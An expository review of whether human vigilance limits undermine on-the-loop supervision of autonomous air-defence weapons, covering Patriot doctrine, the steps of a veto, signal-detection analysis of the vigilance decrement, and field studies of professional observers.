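# Whether Vigilance Limits Undermine Human-on-the-Loop Oversight of Autonomous Weapons

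## What it means to supervise a weapon that can fire without approval

Some weapons can select a target and fire at it without human approval. Armed forces use them mainly to defend bases, ships and territory against missiles that arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for a person to handle each one. They usually keep a human supervisor in charge. On a quiet shift at an air-defence battery, the supervisor has almost nothing to do but watch a display on which nothing unusual happens. The supervisor's job is to notice when the weapon is about to fire at something it should not, such as an allied jet it has classified as a missile, and stop the shot.

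In 2004, a year after Patriot air-defence units in Iraq had shot down two friendly aircraft, US Army Major General Michael Vane sent an email asking how to establish vigilance at the proper time. He summed up the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, led the inquiry that followed. In his field, vigilance means staying ready to notice rare and unpredictable signals.

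### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons classify them by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, selects and fires. A human-in-the-loop system cannot fire until a human approves the engagement. A human-on-the-loop system acts on its own unless a human supervisor stops it. A human-out-of-the-loop system selects targets and fires without any human input. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against such weapons, used these three categories in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*.

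The US military uses nearly the same categories under different names. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so it counts as autonomous even when its supervisor is fully attentive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary, roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous and "on the loop" with operator-supervised.

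The image of a loop blurs the difference between requiring human approval and allowing only a human veto, though DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants its appeal as a simplification. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace it with a causal test based on what happens if the human does nothing. A process that needs human approval does not go ahead, while one that a human can only veto runs to its end.

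Older scales of automation tend to obscure the difference between approving a shot and vetoing one. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. The scale presents this as one step among ten, but Baum and Laux object that the human role changes in kind between the two levels. For weapons the objection is strong, because the change reverses the effect of a lapse. A battery that needs approval won't fire if its operator stops paying attention, so a real attacker may get through, while a battery that fires unless vetoed will attack whatever it has selected, rightly or wrongly.

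A supervisor who checks a correct engagement and lets it run has no causal effect on that shot. Baum and Laux argue that watching still has value because the supervisor would have stopped a bad shot. But the outcome would have been the same if the supervisor had never looked at the screen, so months of correct engagements without a veto give very little evidence about whether anyone was paying attention.

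### Approving and vetoing on the Patriot

Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army first fielded in 1984, has both kinds of control, and its crew can switch between them. *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), a Department of the Army field manual for Patriot units, describes both modes. The computers evaluate every track, work out which are hostile and threatening, and rank them for engagement, but the next step depends on the mode.

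| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does with a target | Recommends it and waits | Engages it |
| What the operator must do | Authorise the shot | Halt the shot if it is wrong |
| If the operator does nothing | No missile leaves the launcher | The missile leaves the launcher |
| Type of control | In the loop | On the loop |

Hawley notes that in either mode the operator can still abort a missile in flight. The last chance to veto therefore comes some time after launch.

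One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down ballistic missiles in a nuclear war. Once Safeguard had permission to begin, its computers mostly ran the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for the opening salvo of a nuclear exchange at the edge of space. But Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace full of other traffic, where a system is much more likely to misclassify or misidentify objects. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it instructed units not to use the automatic mode.

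That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for a person to take a direct part in it. A crew that insists on approving each shot during a mass attack may also be overwhelmed. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation in those conditions, but he argues that after the war the Army trusted the automatic mode more than it deserved.

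He also criticizes Patriot's automatic mode for being close to all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs. This seems to conflict with the Army's own account in *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, which gives the operator power to override any automatic engagement decision. The two descriptions can both be true, because the manual establishes that the operator has a stop command and the authority to use it, but not that a crew will have good moments to use it, with enough information to know that it should.

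### Other weapons with a supervisor

Patriot is an area air defence system, in which a crew at a control station watches a wide stretch of sky and can halt an engagement. Three other kinds of weapon raise the same issue.

- Close-in naval guns, such as the American Phalanx, fire at missiles in their last seconds of flight towards a ship. The crew puts the gun into automatic operation and can order it to hold fire.
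- Rocket and mortar defences protect bases on land against projectiles with similarly short flights. A supervisor on the base can hold fire, for instance when a friendly aircraft crosses the line of fire.
- Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area until they find something to attack, then dive into it. Their supervision ranges from close piloting to none.

The naval guns and base defences belong to a category of weapons that the Department of Defense treats as routine. An operator supervises these weapons, which protect crewed vehicles or staffed installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The category covers only materiel targets (equipment, not people).

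Loitering munitions are harder to classify, as several examples from Just Security show. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, could find and destroy enemy radars by itself. Human operators largely piloted early versions of the American Switchblade 600 and gave up control only at the final dive. Anduril, the maker of the Altius drones, has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which would put that person in the loop. Ukrainian intelligence reports that the Russian V2U can select and strike targets with no operator involved. The kind of control a weapon is under depends not only on its hardware but also, in large part, on how a military decides to run it, as the mode switch on a Patriot console shows.

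Uneventful shifts are also hardest on crews who must keep a weapon ready around the clock for an attack that may never come. A loitering munition flies for a limited time towards an expected fight, and a lost radio link may be a bigger problem for its supervisor than boredom.

### The four steps of a veto

A veto is an order that stops an engagement the machine has begun or is about to begin. For it to save the wrong target, four things have to go right:

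1. The supervisor notices the engagement.
2. The supervisor recognises it as wrong.
3. The supervisor decides to stop it within the engagement window, the time between the first sign of the engagement and the last moment at which a stop is possible.
4. The supervisor has a stop command, and the command takes effect.

The list overlaps with a standard account of situation awareness, in which an operator perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean and predicts what will happen next. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, applies this account to these weapons. An operator must do all three to exercise a veto, and the system must also carry out the veto. The study treats that last requirement separately as "directability", the ability to influence the system.

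Underload, or having too little to do, most directly impairs an operator's ability to notice what is happening. According to Hawley and colleagues, designers look first for work that overloads an operator, although underload can be more troublesome. They cite vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little was happening. Designers often respond by making operators keep a log, but this helps less than one would hope because people can write entries without taking in what they mean.

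Lapses in vigilance also affect the steps after detection. Operators who have been out of the loop are slower to detect an abnormal situation, and Hawley adds that they then take longer to regain control. He interprets General Vane's "minute of panic" as the crew's scramble to work out what was happening. An expert whom Puscas interviewed similarly observed that when something suddenly happens in a quiet command centre, it is difficult to make sense of, however good the interface. A bored supervisor may therefore notice the launch but not understand it in time.

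Recognition, timing and the stop command can each fail even when the supervisor is wide awake. Recognition fails when the display is wrong. If the software labels a friendly jet as an incoming missile, an attentive supervisor sees a missile on the screen and needs some independent reason to doubt it. According to Hawley, the Army's training before 2003 taught Patriot crews to trust the system without question and drilled them in rote procedures, so even an alert crew could have no practice in challenging the system's output.

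Supervision fails when the time available to intervene is shorter than human judgement requires. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, which happens too quickly for the driver to meaningfully supervise it in real time. A gun that fires at a missile seconds before it hits a ship comes close to this case. More sleep or shorter watches would not give the operator more time to intervene.

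A stop command fails if the weapon never receives it or is never able to accept it. A 2021 UN report on the war in Libya described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were acting fully autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes, according to Just Security. But if the report is right that there was no connection, nobody could have called off an attack, however closely they were watching.

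### How much of the problem is vigilance?

Because a veto needs every step, the chance of success is a product:

P(successful veto) = P(notice) × P(recognise, having noticed) × P(decide in time, having recognised) × P(stop takes effect, having decided)

How much better vigilance would improve a veto depends on the other factors, as two invented examples show. If a supervisor notices 70 per cent of wrong engagements and the other three factors are 60, 80 and 95 per cent, the veto works about 32 per cent of the time. Perfect attention would raise that to only about 46 per cent. If the supervisor notices 20 per cent but the other three factors are each 95 per cent, the veto works about 17 per cent of the time, and perfect attention would raise that to about 86 per cent. Both vetoes are unreliable, but poor vigilance is the main cause only in the second example.

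Experts tend to discuss the causes together. Hawley writes that reliable supervisory control of a complex automated system is, in many respects, an unreasonable expectation. He considers two demands the most problematic, sustained vigilance and the broad awareness needed for a good decision to intervene, but he also blames poor training, command climate and the all-or-none design. Puscas also calls the expectation of sustained vigilance unreasonable, but she cites Hawley among her sources, so her judgement is not fully independent. These are expert judgements, and they do not establish how much each factor contributes.

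Whether to call a supervised weapon autonomous depends on how well the supervision works. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" when the supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. Hawley, an Army psychologist who does not oppose highly automated air defence, similarly writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. Both agree that having a person at the console is not enough unless that person can effectively veto an attack.

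The question is whether poor vigilance makes the veto unreliable, and how much of the unreliability has other causes. If most failures begin with a supervisor who did not notice a problem, militaries could prevent many of them with shorter watches, better alerts and second observers. But even a rested, fully attentive crew would let many wrong engagements through if most failures begin later, with a false label on the screen, only a few seconds to act, or a command that arrives too late.

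## How detection falls during a long, quiet watch

The first step of a veto is noticing, which psychologists began to study because of a wartime failure. During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips that revealed German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) dates the request to 1943.

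### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth built a simplified version of the task outside the aircraft. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move like a clock hand around a blank white surface. The pointer jumped 0.3 inches every second, but occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches instead, and participants had to press a key after each of these double jumps. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than one jump in a hundred was a double jump.

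*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on the work of tank crews, describes an experiment in which participants watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour rest. Detections fell by about 10 per cent after the first 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Participants who rested after the first half-hour recovered fully.

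Other laboratories found the same pattern of decline, but with different miss rates. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces three early curves from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. In the best of them, observers missed about 15 per cent of signals at the start and 25 per cent by the end. In the other two, they missed roughly 30 per cent at the start and nearly half by the end. If the other three steps of a veto stayed the same, the decline in the best curve would cut the chance of a successful veto by about an eighth, and the decline in each of the other two would cut it by about a quarter.

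Those curves also show that fresh observers miss many signals. Teichner (1972) compared 37 studies that used simple signals and found that the percentage detected depended mainly on observers' starting level and the nature of the signal. A supervisor who has just begun a watch may therefore already miss many signals.

*Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review for Sandia National Laboratories on guards who watch a site perimeter, reports that detection typically stops declining after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the decline in the first 15. If the laboratory pattern carries over to trained crews, a supervisor on a shift of several hours would spend nearly all of it at a reduced detection rate.

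Mackworth also tested whether people did better when they had more reason to try. He told one group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals. This had no effect. Another group watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. After an hour they received a single call urging them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. Shalev calls it a motivating message, but Klein and Feltmate count the call as an interruption and write that urging people to be attentive had no effect. Because the call both interrupted and encouraged the group, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

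### Sensitivity and the response criterion

An observer may miss a signal because they could not tell it from the background, or because they saw something but did not think it was enough to report. In the early 1960s, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent and others began to separate these two causes using signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some evidence that a signal is present. Signals give more evidence on average, but the amount varies, so some non-signals look more like signals than some real signals do. The observer sets a threshold and reports any event whose evidence exceeds it.

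Two rates are enough to estimate what the observer is doing. The hit rate, H, is the share of signals that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-signals that the observer wrongly reports. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages for signals and non-signals. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the observer is equally ready to make either kind of error and rises as the observer demands more evidence.

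A hypothetical observer begins a watch with a hit rate of 85 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Since z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.05) is −1.645, d′ is 2.68 and c is 0.30. An hour later, the hit rate has dropped to 70 per cent. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| An hour later, if the observer has become more cautious | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
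| An hour later, if the observer tells signals from non-signals less well | 70% | 13% | 1.65 | 0.30 |
| An hour later, if the observer is not attending 18% of the time | 70% | 4.1% | 2.26 | 0.61 |

A cautious observer can still see signals almost as well as before. An observer with worse discrimination raises more false alarms. An inattentive observer sees as well as before and uses the same threshold while looking, yet the formulas give both a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett suggested in 1963 that much depends on whether the observer decides to attend to the display at all. Klein and Feltmate still regard periods without any response as hard to distinguish from a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

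Each kind of miss needs a different remedy. A cautious supervisor may notice that a track looks odd but let it pass because it doesn't seem odd enough. Changing the supervisor's expectations and the penalty for a mistaken stop would help more than a sharper screen. According to See, detections rise when experimenters change the rewards and penalties to favour reporting. If the supervisor has become worse at telling right engagements from wrong ones, the designer can make the difference larger on the display. If the supervisor is inattentive, the remedy is something that brings their eyes back to the screen, such as an alarm or a break.

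In air defence, the criterion also depends on orders and training. The Patriot crews Hawley described were instructed to trust the system without question, so they had reason to require a lot of evidence before stopping a shot, even in the first minute of a watch.

### Which tasks lose sensitivity

Early experiments gave conflicting results about which change occurs. In 1963 Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more cautious about reporting a signal as a watch went on, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity (d′) fell when observers watched a steadily moving clock hand for occasional pauses. Much of the later work tried to explain the conflict by differences between the tasks. By 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had reviewed about 30 further applications of the theory. According to Klein and Feltmate, he concluded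 that observers' criterion for reporting a signal consistently became stricter, and that this change often accounted for the entire decline in detection. Where d′ fell by a statistically significant amount, it fell by about 20 per cent.

Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies proposed that sensitivity falls only when two conditions are both met. First, the event rate is high, meaning many events arrive per minute, whether or not they are signals. Second, the observer has to compare each event with a standard held in memory, which researchers call a successive task. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the comparison is in front of the observer at once.

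Parasuraman tested the idea in 1979 by playing participants either 15 or 30 sounds per minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, a simultaneous task. Others heard a tone every time and had to report when it was slightly louder than usual, a successive task. Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups over 45 minutes, as they would if everyone grew more cautious about reporting a signal. Sensitivity declined only in the group that did the successive task at the fast rate.

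The 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues made the loss of sensitivity look much more common. They gathered 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 separate conditions, and compared d′ or a similar measure in the first and last periods of each watch. The great majority of conditions showed a loss. The mean effect size was 0.73 and the median 0.55, with wide variation. (They divided the change by the error term for time on task, so these figures do not mean that observers lost 0.73 units of d′.)

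See and colleagues added a distinction between sensory signals, such as a change in brightness or loudness, and symbolic ones, such as a particular digit. In their regression, which covered rates from 5 to 60 events per minute, the effect of event rate was different for each combination.

| | Sensory signal | Symbolic signal |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous comparison | Predicted loss shrinks modestly as events speed up | Predicted loss grows from near zero to about 0.5 |
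| Successive comparison | Predicted loss grows from near zero to about 1.0 | Predicted loss shrinks modestly as events speed up |

A weapon supervisor mostly reads symbols. If the supervisor can check a hostile label against a track's speed and height on the same screen, and few tracks arrive, the regression predicts almost no loss of sensitivity. If the supervisor has to remember a briefing about friendly flights to make the check, it is a successive task with symbols, and a slower pace would probably not help. These predictions extrapolate from student volunteers and simple displays, but they suggest that a quiet night does not necessarily reduce a supervisor's ability to tell a bad engagement from a good one.

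Critics have since questioned how much of the sensitivity loss in the meta-analysis was real. In 2016 David Thomson and colleagues argued that modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that observers make almost no false alarms. Suppose an observer's true false-alarm rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. In a session with 300 non-signals, the experimenter will usually count no false alarms at either rate. Because the recorded count is already zero, it can't fall along with the hits, so calculated sensitivity drops even though the observer has only become more cautious.

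They tested this by asking people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, they replaced some of the ordinary non-targets with names of creatures without four legs, which drew more false alarms. Sensitivity appeared to fall when they analysed all the responses together. But when they compared the targets only with these other creatures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared, while the shift towards caution remained.

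Nicholas Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that the argument had theoretical and methodological faults, and Klein and Feltmate agree that it ignored large parts of the literature. Still, simulations by Jason McCarley and colleagues in 2021 confirmed that one popular measure of sensitivity, A′, falls when only the criterion has changed. In the same simulations, a corrected version of d′ was much less prone to this error.

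A newer method separates the three kinds of miss by varying the strength of the signal. If observers become more cautious, they need a stronger signal before they respond. If their discrimination worsens, detection improves less steeply as signals get stronger. If their attention lapses, they sometimes miss even the strongest signals. McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used this method in 2021 and found good evidence of all three. In 2022, Rafael Román-Caballero and colleagues applied it to data from a large earlier study and found lapses where the earlier analysis had found a loss of sensitivity.

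The two 2025 reviews differ slightly on this evidence. Hemmerich and colleagues note that studies after McCarley and Yamani's have confirmed only caution and lapses as robust causes of the decline. Klein and Feltmate accept that lapses and very low false-alarm rates can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't, but they consider it unwarranted to conclude that no task produces a real loss. They want researchers to repeat the 1995 meta-analysis with better measures. Until someone does, it is safest to treat its figure of 0.73 as an upper estimate of the loss in sensitivity.

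### Event rate, salience and rarity

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals faster and more accurately when background events are few, as on a quiet watch, even if the chance that any one event is a signal stays the same. Observers can rest briefly between events that come at regular intervals. When Mark Scerbo and colleagues made the intervals irregular, as they are for arriving aircraft and missiles, people had to watch continuously and performed worse.

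Observers also detect more salient signals more often. Larger signals are easier to detect, as are longer ones, up to about four seconds. In one experiment that the chapter describes, people listening for a faint pulse began to detect more pulses when the experimenters turned up the volume halfway through the session. Combining sight and sound also helps. In a 1976 study that See cites, observers detected 40.5 per cent of visual signals, 53.4 per cent of auditory signals and 60 per cent of signals that they could both see and hear.

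A weapon's designer has to decide what to make salient. A loud, bright launch warning will probably make a supervisor look up. But if correct and wrong engagements set off the same warning, it helps the supervisor notice that the system is firing, not that it has made an error. The evidence of error may be a small inconsistency in a track's height or route, which is much more like Mackworth's double jump than the launch warning is.

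The rarity of signals harms detection most. According to Grier, Warm and colleagues, critical signals make up only 2 to 5 per cent of events in a typical laboratory task and may be rarer at work. Some sentries keep six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant, according to See. In 1969, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun measured the effect of rarity by showing people a row of six disks every two seconds and asking them to report when one was slightly larger. They varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2 to 36 per cent. People made fewer hits and fewer false alarms when the larger disk was rarer. Their criterion also became stricter over time, especially at the low rates, while d′ did not change.

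The same problem occurs in visual search, where a person looks through a cluttered image, such as an X-ray of a suitcase, for a target that may be anywhere in it. Searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it does not require a long watch. According to See, airport screeners at Newark failed 20 of 22 covert tests in 2006. Rarity may have contributed, but tests of this kind cannot separate its effect from those of concealment, poor training or haste.

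Missing rare targets can be a rational result of trying to avoid mistakes. An observer who wants the lowest total cost of errors should report a signal only when the evidence for it, as a likelihood ratio, exceeds

β = [P(non-signal) ÷ P(signal)] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

and the matching criterion is c = ln β ÷ d′. Give the earlier observer, with a d′ of 2.68, equal costs for both errors. If half of all events are signals, the best criterion is zero and the observer detects 91 per cent of them. If one event in a hundred is a signal, the best criterion rises to 1.71 and the observer detects only about 35 per cent. The observer's eyesight and attention are the same in both cases. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion drops back to about 0.25, and detections return to 86 per cent at the price of false alarms on about 5.5 per cent of non-signals.

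A supervisor who believes that wrong engagements almost never happen will, by the same reasoning, let more of them through. Shooting down an allied aircraft and stopping the defence against a real missile are both terrible, so a commander cannot simply declare every miss 50 times worse than a false stop. At a rate of one false stop in 18, many crews would soon be ordered to leave the system alone.

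Changing how often operators expect a signal is more promising than urging them to stay alert. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies which found that people who had practised with frequent signals did better in a later test than people who had practised with rare ones, whether signals in that test were frequent or rare.

### Why detection falls over time

Expectation can also explain part of the decline within a single watch. Angus Craig proposed in 1978 that people start out expecting too many signals, then gradually adjust their reports to match what they experience. Klein and Feltmate write that his analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this. His proposal explains why people grow more cautious about reporting signals, but not why they have lapses. There are four other, competing explanations for lapses and for any true loss of sensitivity.

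**Falling arousal.** According to the oldest of the four accounts, a monotonous task does too little to keep the brain awake. If so, stimulants should help. In 2002, Grottick and Higgins tested this on two-year-old rats, whose detections declined over time much as people's do, and found that nicotine, amphetamine or caffeine reversed the decline. The account also fits a study, described by See, in which aircraft-tracking operators' detection fell over time only on the midnight shift. Neither result shows that arousal is the whole cause, because stimulants may also help a distracted brain, and people's detection declines in daytime experiments too.

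Resource theory holds that watching for rare signals is hard work, even when it looks idle, and uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the observer can restore it. In 2014 See judged that this theory had the broadest support, but acknowledged that nobody had established what the resource physically is. Brain imaging has linked the decline in detection to changes in cerebral blood flow and metabolism, but a person who has stopped trying might show the same changes.

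Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that repetition lulls observers into a mindless routine, so they withdraw effort from the task. To encourage this, they built a test in which people press a key for every ordinary event and hold back for the rare signal. People who were more absent-minded in everyday life made more errors on it.

In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested whether detection falls because people become mindless or because their attention is depleted. They had 64 students inspect pictures of electronic parts for 50 minutes, at 20 pictures a minute, of which 5 per cent showed a damaged part. Half pressed a key for damaged parts, and half pressed it for good parts and held back for damaged ones. If the second task made people mindless, they should have reported less effort and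 stress. Detections declined in both groups, and both rated the work about equally demanding, near the upper end of the scale and far above a simple card-sorting task. Both also reported more distress than the card sorters.

This is strong evidence against the idea that observers run on autopilot, but it supports depletion less directly. Only 16 students in each group rated workload, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. People may also find it exhausting to keep refocusing on a screen when their minds wander.

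According to McGarry, Neilson and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, the account in which observers' minds wander to other thoughts has replaced the mindlessness account, in which their minds go blank. See describes a study in which 42 working CCTV operators watched 90 minutes of footage from diamond-processing plants. About 23 per cent lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. The operators kept disengaging and returning, which looks more like drifting attention than the steady depletion of a mental resource. Román-Caballero's evidence for lapses also fits the mind-wandering account, although the data cannot show whether a person who lapsed was daydreaming, dozing or worn out.

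Resource-control theory is a compromise in which people have about as much attention as before but become less able to keep it on the task, so more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. Hemmerich and colleagues similarly see the decline in detection as a failure to focus continuously on the target. They think arousal affects this failure but does not define it. Klein and Feltmate do not expect any single theory to be enough, and think several causes often operate together, in proportions that vary with the situation.

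For whoever runs a watch, the disagreement matters more for what supervisors do between breaks than for the breaks themselves. Each account fits Mackworth's finding that a half-hour break restored performance. If the cause is low arousal or drifting thoughts, a second task might keep a supervisor engaged, but if attention is running out, the extra task would use it up sooner. Until the telephone rang, Mackworth's participants who had to wait for a call did worse overall than those who only watched the clock.

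## Whether the laboratory findings hold for trained military operators

Most of the evidence that detection falls during a watch comes from volunteers who looked at simple displays for an hour or two. A weapon supervisor has trained for the job, knows the equipment and may be in danger from any missile they miss. The laboratory findings on how many signals observers miss when fresh, and on how much worse they get as the watch goes on, might or might not apply to such a person. Training could reduce the number of signals missed at the start without changing the later decline.

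### Reasons to doubt the laboratory

Volunteers in laboratory experiments have little to lose by performing badly. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, recruited psychology students for their first experiment and gave them extra course credit. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, argue that the stakes are low even in experiments that imitate real jobs, because participants know that they can't miss a real cancer or let a real bomb onto an aircraft. They also cite evidence that people who read medical images perform differently in experiments than in the clinic.

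Laboratory signals are unusual too. According to *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research from the American research organisation MITRE, detection falls most when signals are brief, improbable, weak and simple. Mackworth's double jump had all four properties. According to See, faint, fleeting blips are rare on modern displays, and the static, uncluttered screens of traditional experiments look little like those used in much of today's monitoring work. A launch warning on a weapon console, for example, is bright and stays on the screen.

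Laboratory volunteers also know nothing about the situation beyond their instructions. A supervisor at an air-defence battery may know when friendly flights are due and whether the enemy fired last night, and can save effort for the hours when it is most needed. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) argues that designers should stop relying on sustained human attention, but it acknowledges the argument that experienced operators can partly compensate in this way. Doubts about whether laboratory findings transfer to real operations are nearly as old as the field, and See lists critics from Kibler in 1965 to Adams in 1987.

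In *In search of vigilance*, the psychologist Peter Hancock (2013) questions the vigilance decline itself, asking how far experiments create what they measure. In these experiments, someone else decides that the observer must watch, and for how long. The observer adapts to these poor conditions by doing less, which Hancock considers an appropriate adjustment rather than a loss of capacity. He would redescribe the decline as a growth in "invigilance", and he calls it "iatrogenic", a medical term for illness caused by treatment. The pressure to keep attending also helps to explain why people find long vigils stressful. On this view, the people who design displays and jobs are responsible for the problem, not the operators.

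Hancock's argument gives little reason to expect military crews to escape the decline. If enforced watching causes the decline, it should appear wherever an organisation enforces watching, including in a battery on alert, where the supervisor did not choose the task or its pace and can't leave when it becomes dull. On this account, commanders would do better to redesign the job than to look for more attentive people.

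### Studies of professional observers

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in Medline, but only four that had tested for it in real work. Two involved radar operators, one involved baggage screeners and one involved radiologists. None involved sonar operators, sentries or weapon crews, though Medline is a medical database and may omit military reports.

*Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators* (Pigeau and colleagues, 1995) is the study closest to air defence. It studied operators whose job was to spot every aircraft entering Canadian airspace for NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists (ATCS's) on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1982) tested experienced air traffic controllers in a laboratory. Two other papers studied screeners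 who look for weapons in X-ray images of baggage. *Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007) studied screeners during a long inspection session, and *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) studied them during ordinary shifts at an airport. The table compares the results of these four studies with those of three other groups of professionals.

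| Observers | Task and length | Change over time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF radar observers, number not reported | Wartime watches | Detection fell after 30 minutes in searches for submarines and after 45 in searches for aircraft | 1944 report, described by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues |
| 16 NORAD operators | Live air picture with simulated tracks mixed in | Decline on the midnight shift; little or none otherwise | Pigeau and colleagues |
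| 16 air traffic controllers | Simulated radar, 2 hours | Slower detection after 90 minutes, almost no misses | Thackray and Touchstone |
| 30 ship's bridge officers | Simulated bridge, 4-hour watches over 8 days | Slower reactions and more lapses at the end of each watch | See |
| Certified baggage screeners | 4 hours or 1,000 images | Fewer detections and fewer false alarms | Ghylin and colleagues |
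| 22 baggage screeners | Real shifts, up to 60 minutes at a time | Fewer detections only when bags came quickly | Buser and colleagues |
| 360 breast-screening experts | Real mammograms, up to 200 women in a row | No clear change in cancers found, fewer false alarms | Taylor-Phillips and colleagues |

Published accounts of the NORAD study disagree about what it found. Pigeau and colleagues concluded that a decline can occur in real work but is weaker than in the laboratory. See reports no overall effect of time on watch, only a decline between midnight and 7 a.m. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues classify the study as showing no decline. These accounts are compatible if the decline was small by day and clear only at night. *Effects of Night Work, Sleep Loss and Time on Task* (Basner, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2008) also found that night work and lost sleep made volunteers less accurate at spotting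 threats in simulated luggage, which matters for air-defence crews because they work nights. But the NORAD operators were looking for ordinary aircraft, which appear on every shift, so their results are weak evidence of how well an operator would notice an event they may never have seen.

Airports project pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and record how many each screener catches. In the airport study, Buser and colleagues used these test images and found that the hit rate held steady for up to an hour at low and average workloads but fell over time when screeners handled many bags a minute. They also describe a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez with the same pattern. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94 per cent to 92 per cent after 20 minutes and to 87 per cent after 30.

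A quiet watch is more like the slow conveyor belt, where performance held up. But Buser's screeners could stop early if they felt tired, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes, so the results for the last part of the hour come mostly from people who felt able to go on. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), an earlier study by the same group, simulated an hour of screening and also found no decline, with or without breaks, although screeners who took breaks reported less distress. Ghylin and colleagues did find a decline over four hours. Detections and false alarms both fell, sensitivity stayed the same, and screeners spent less of their time actively searching each image.

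The breast-screening study is the largest, with mammograms from more than a million women. The experts took a median of 36 seconds per woman, or about two hours for 200 women. As they went on, they became faster, and the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 per cent. In half of the trial, a second expert read each batch in the opposite order and showed the same trends, so the trends were not due to which cases happened to come early.

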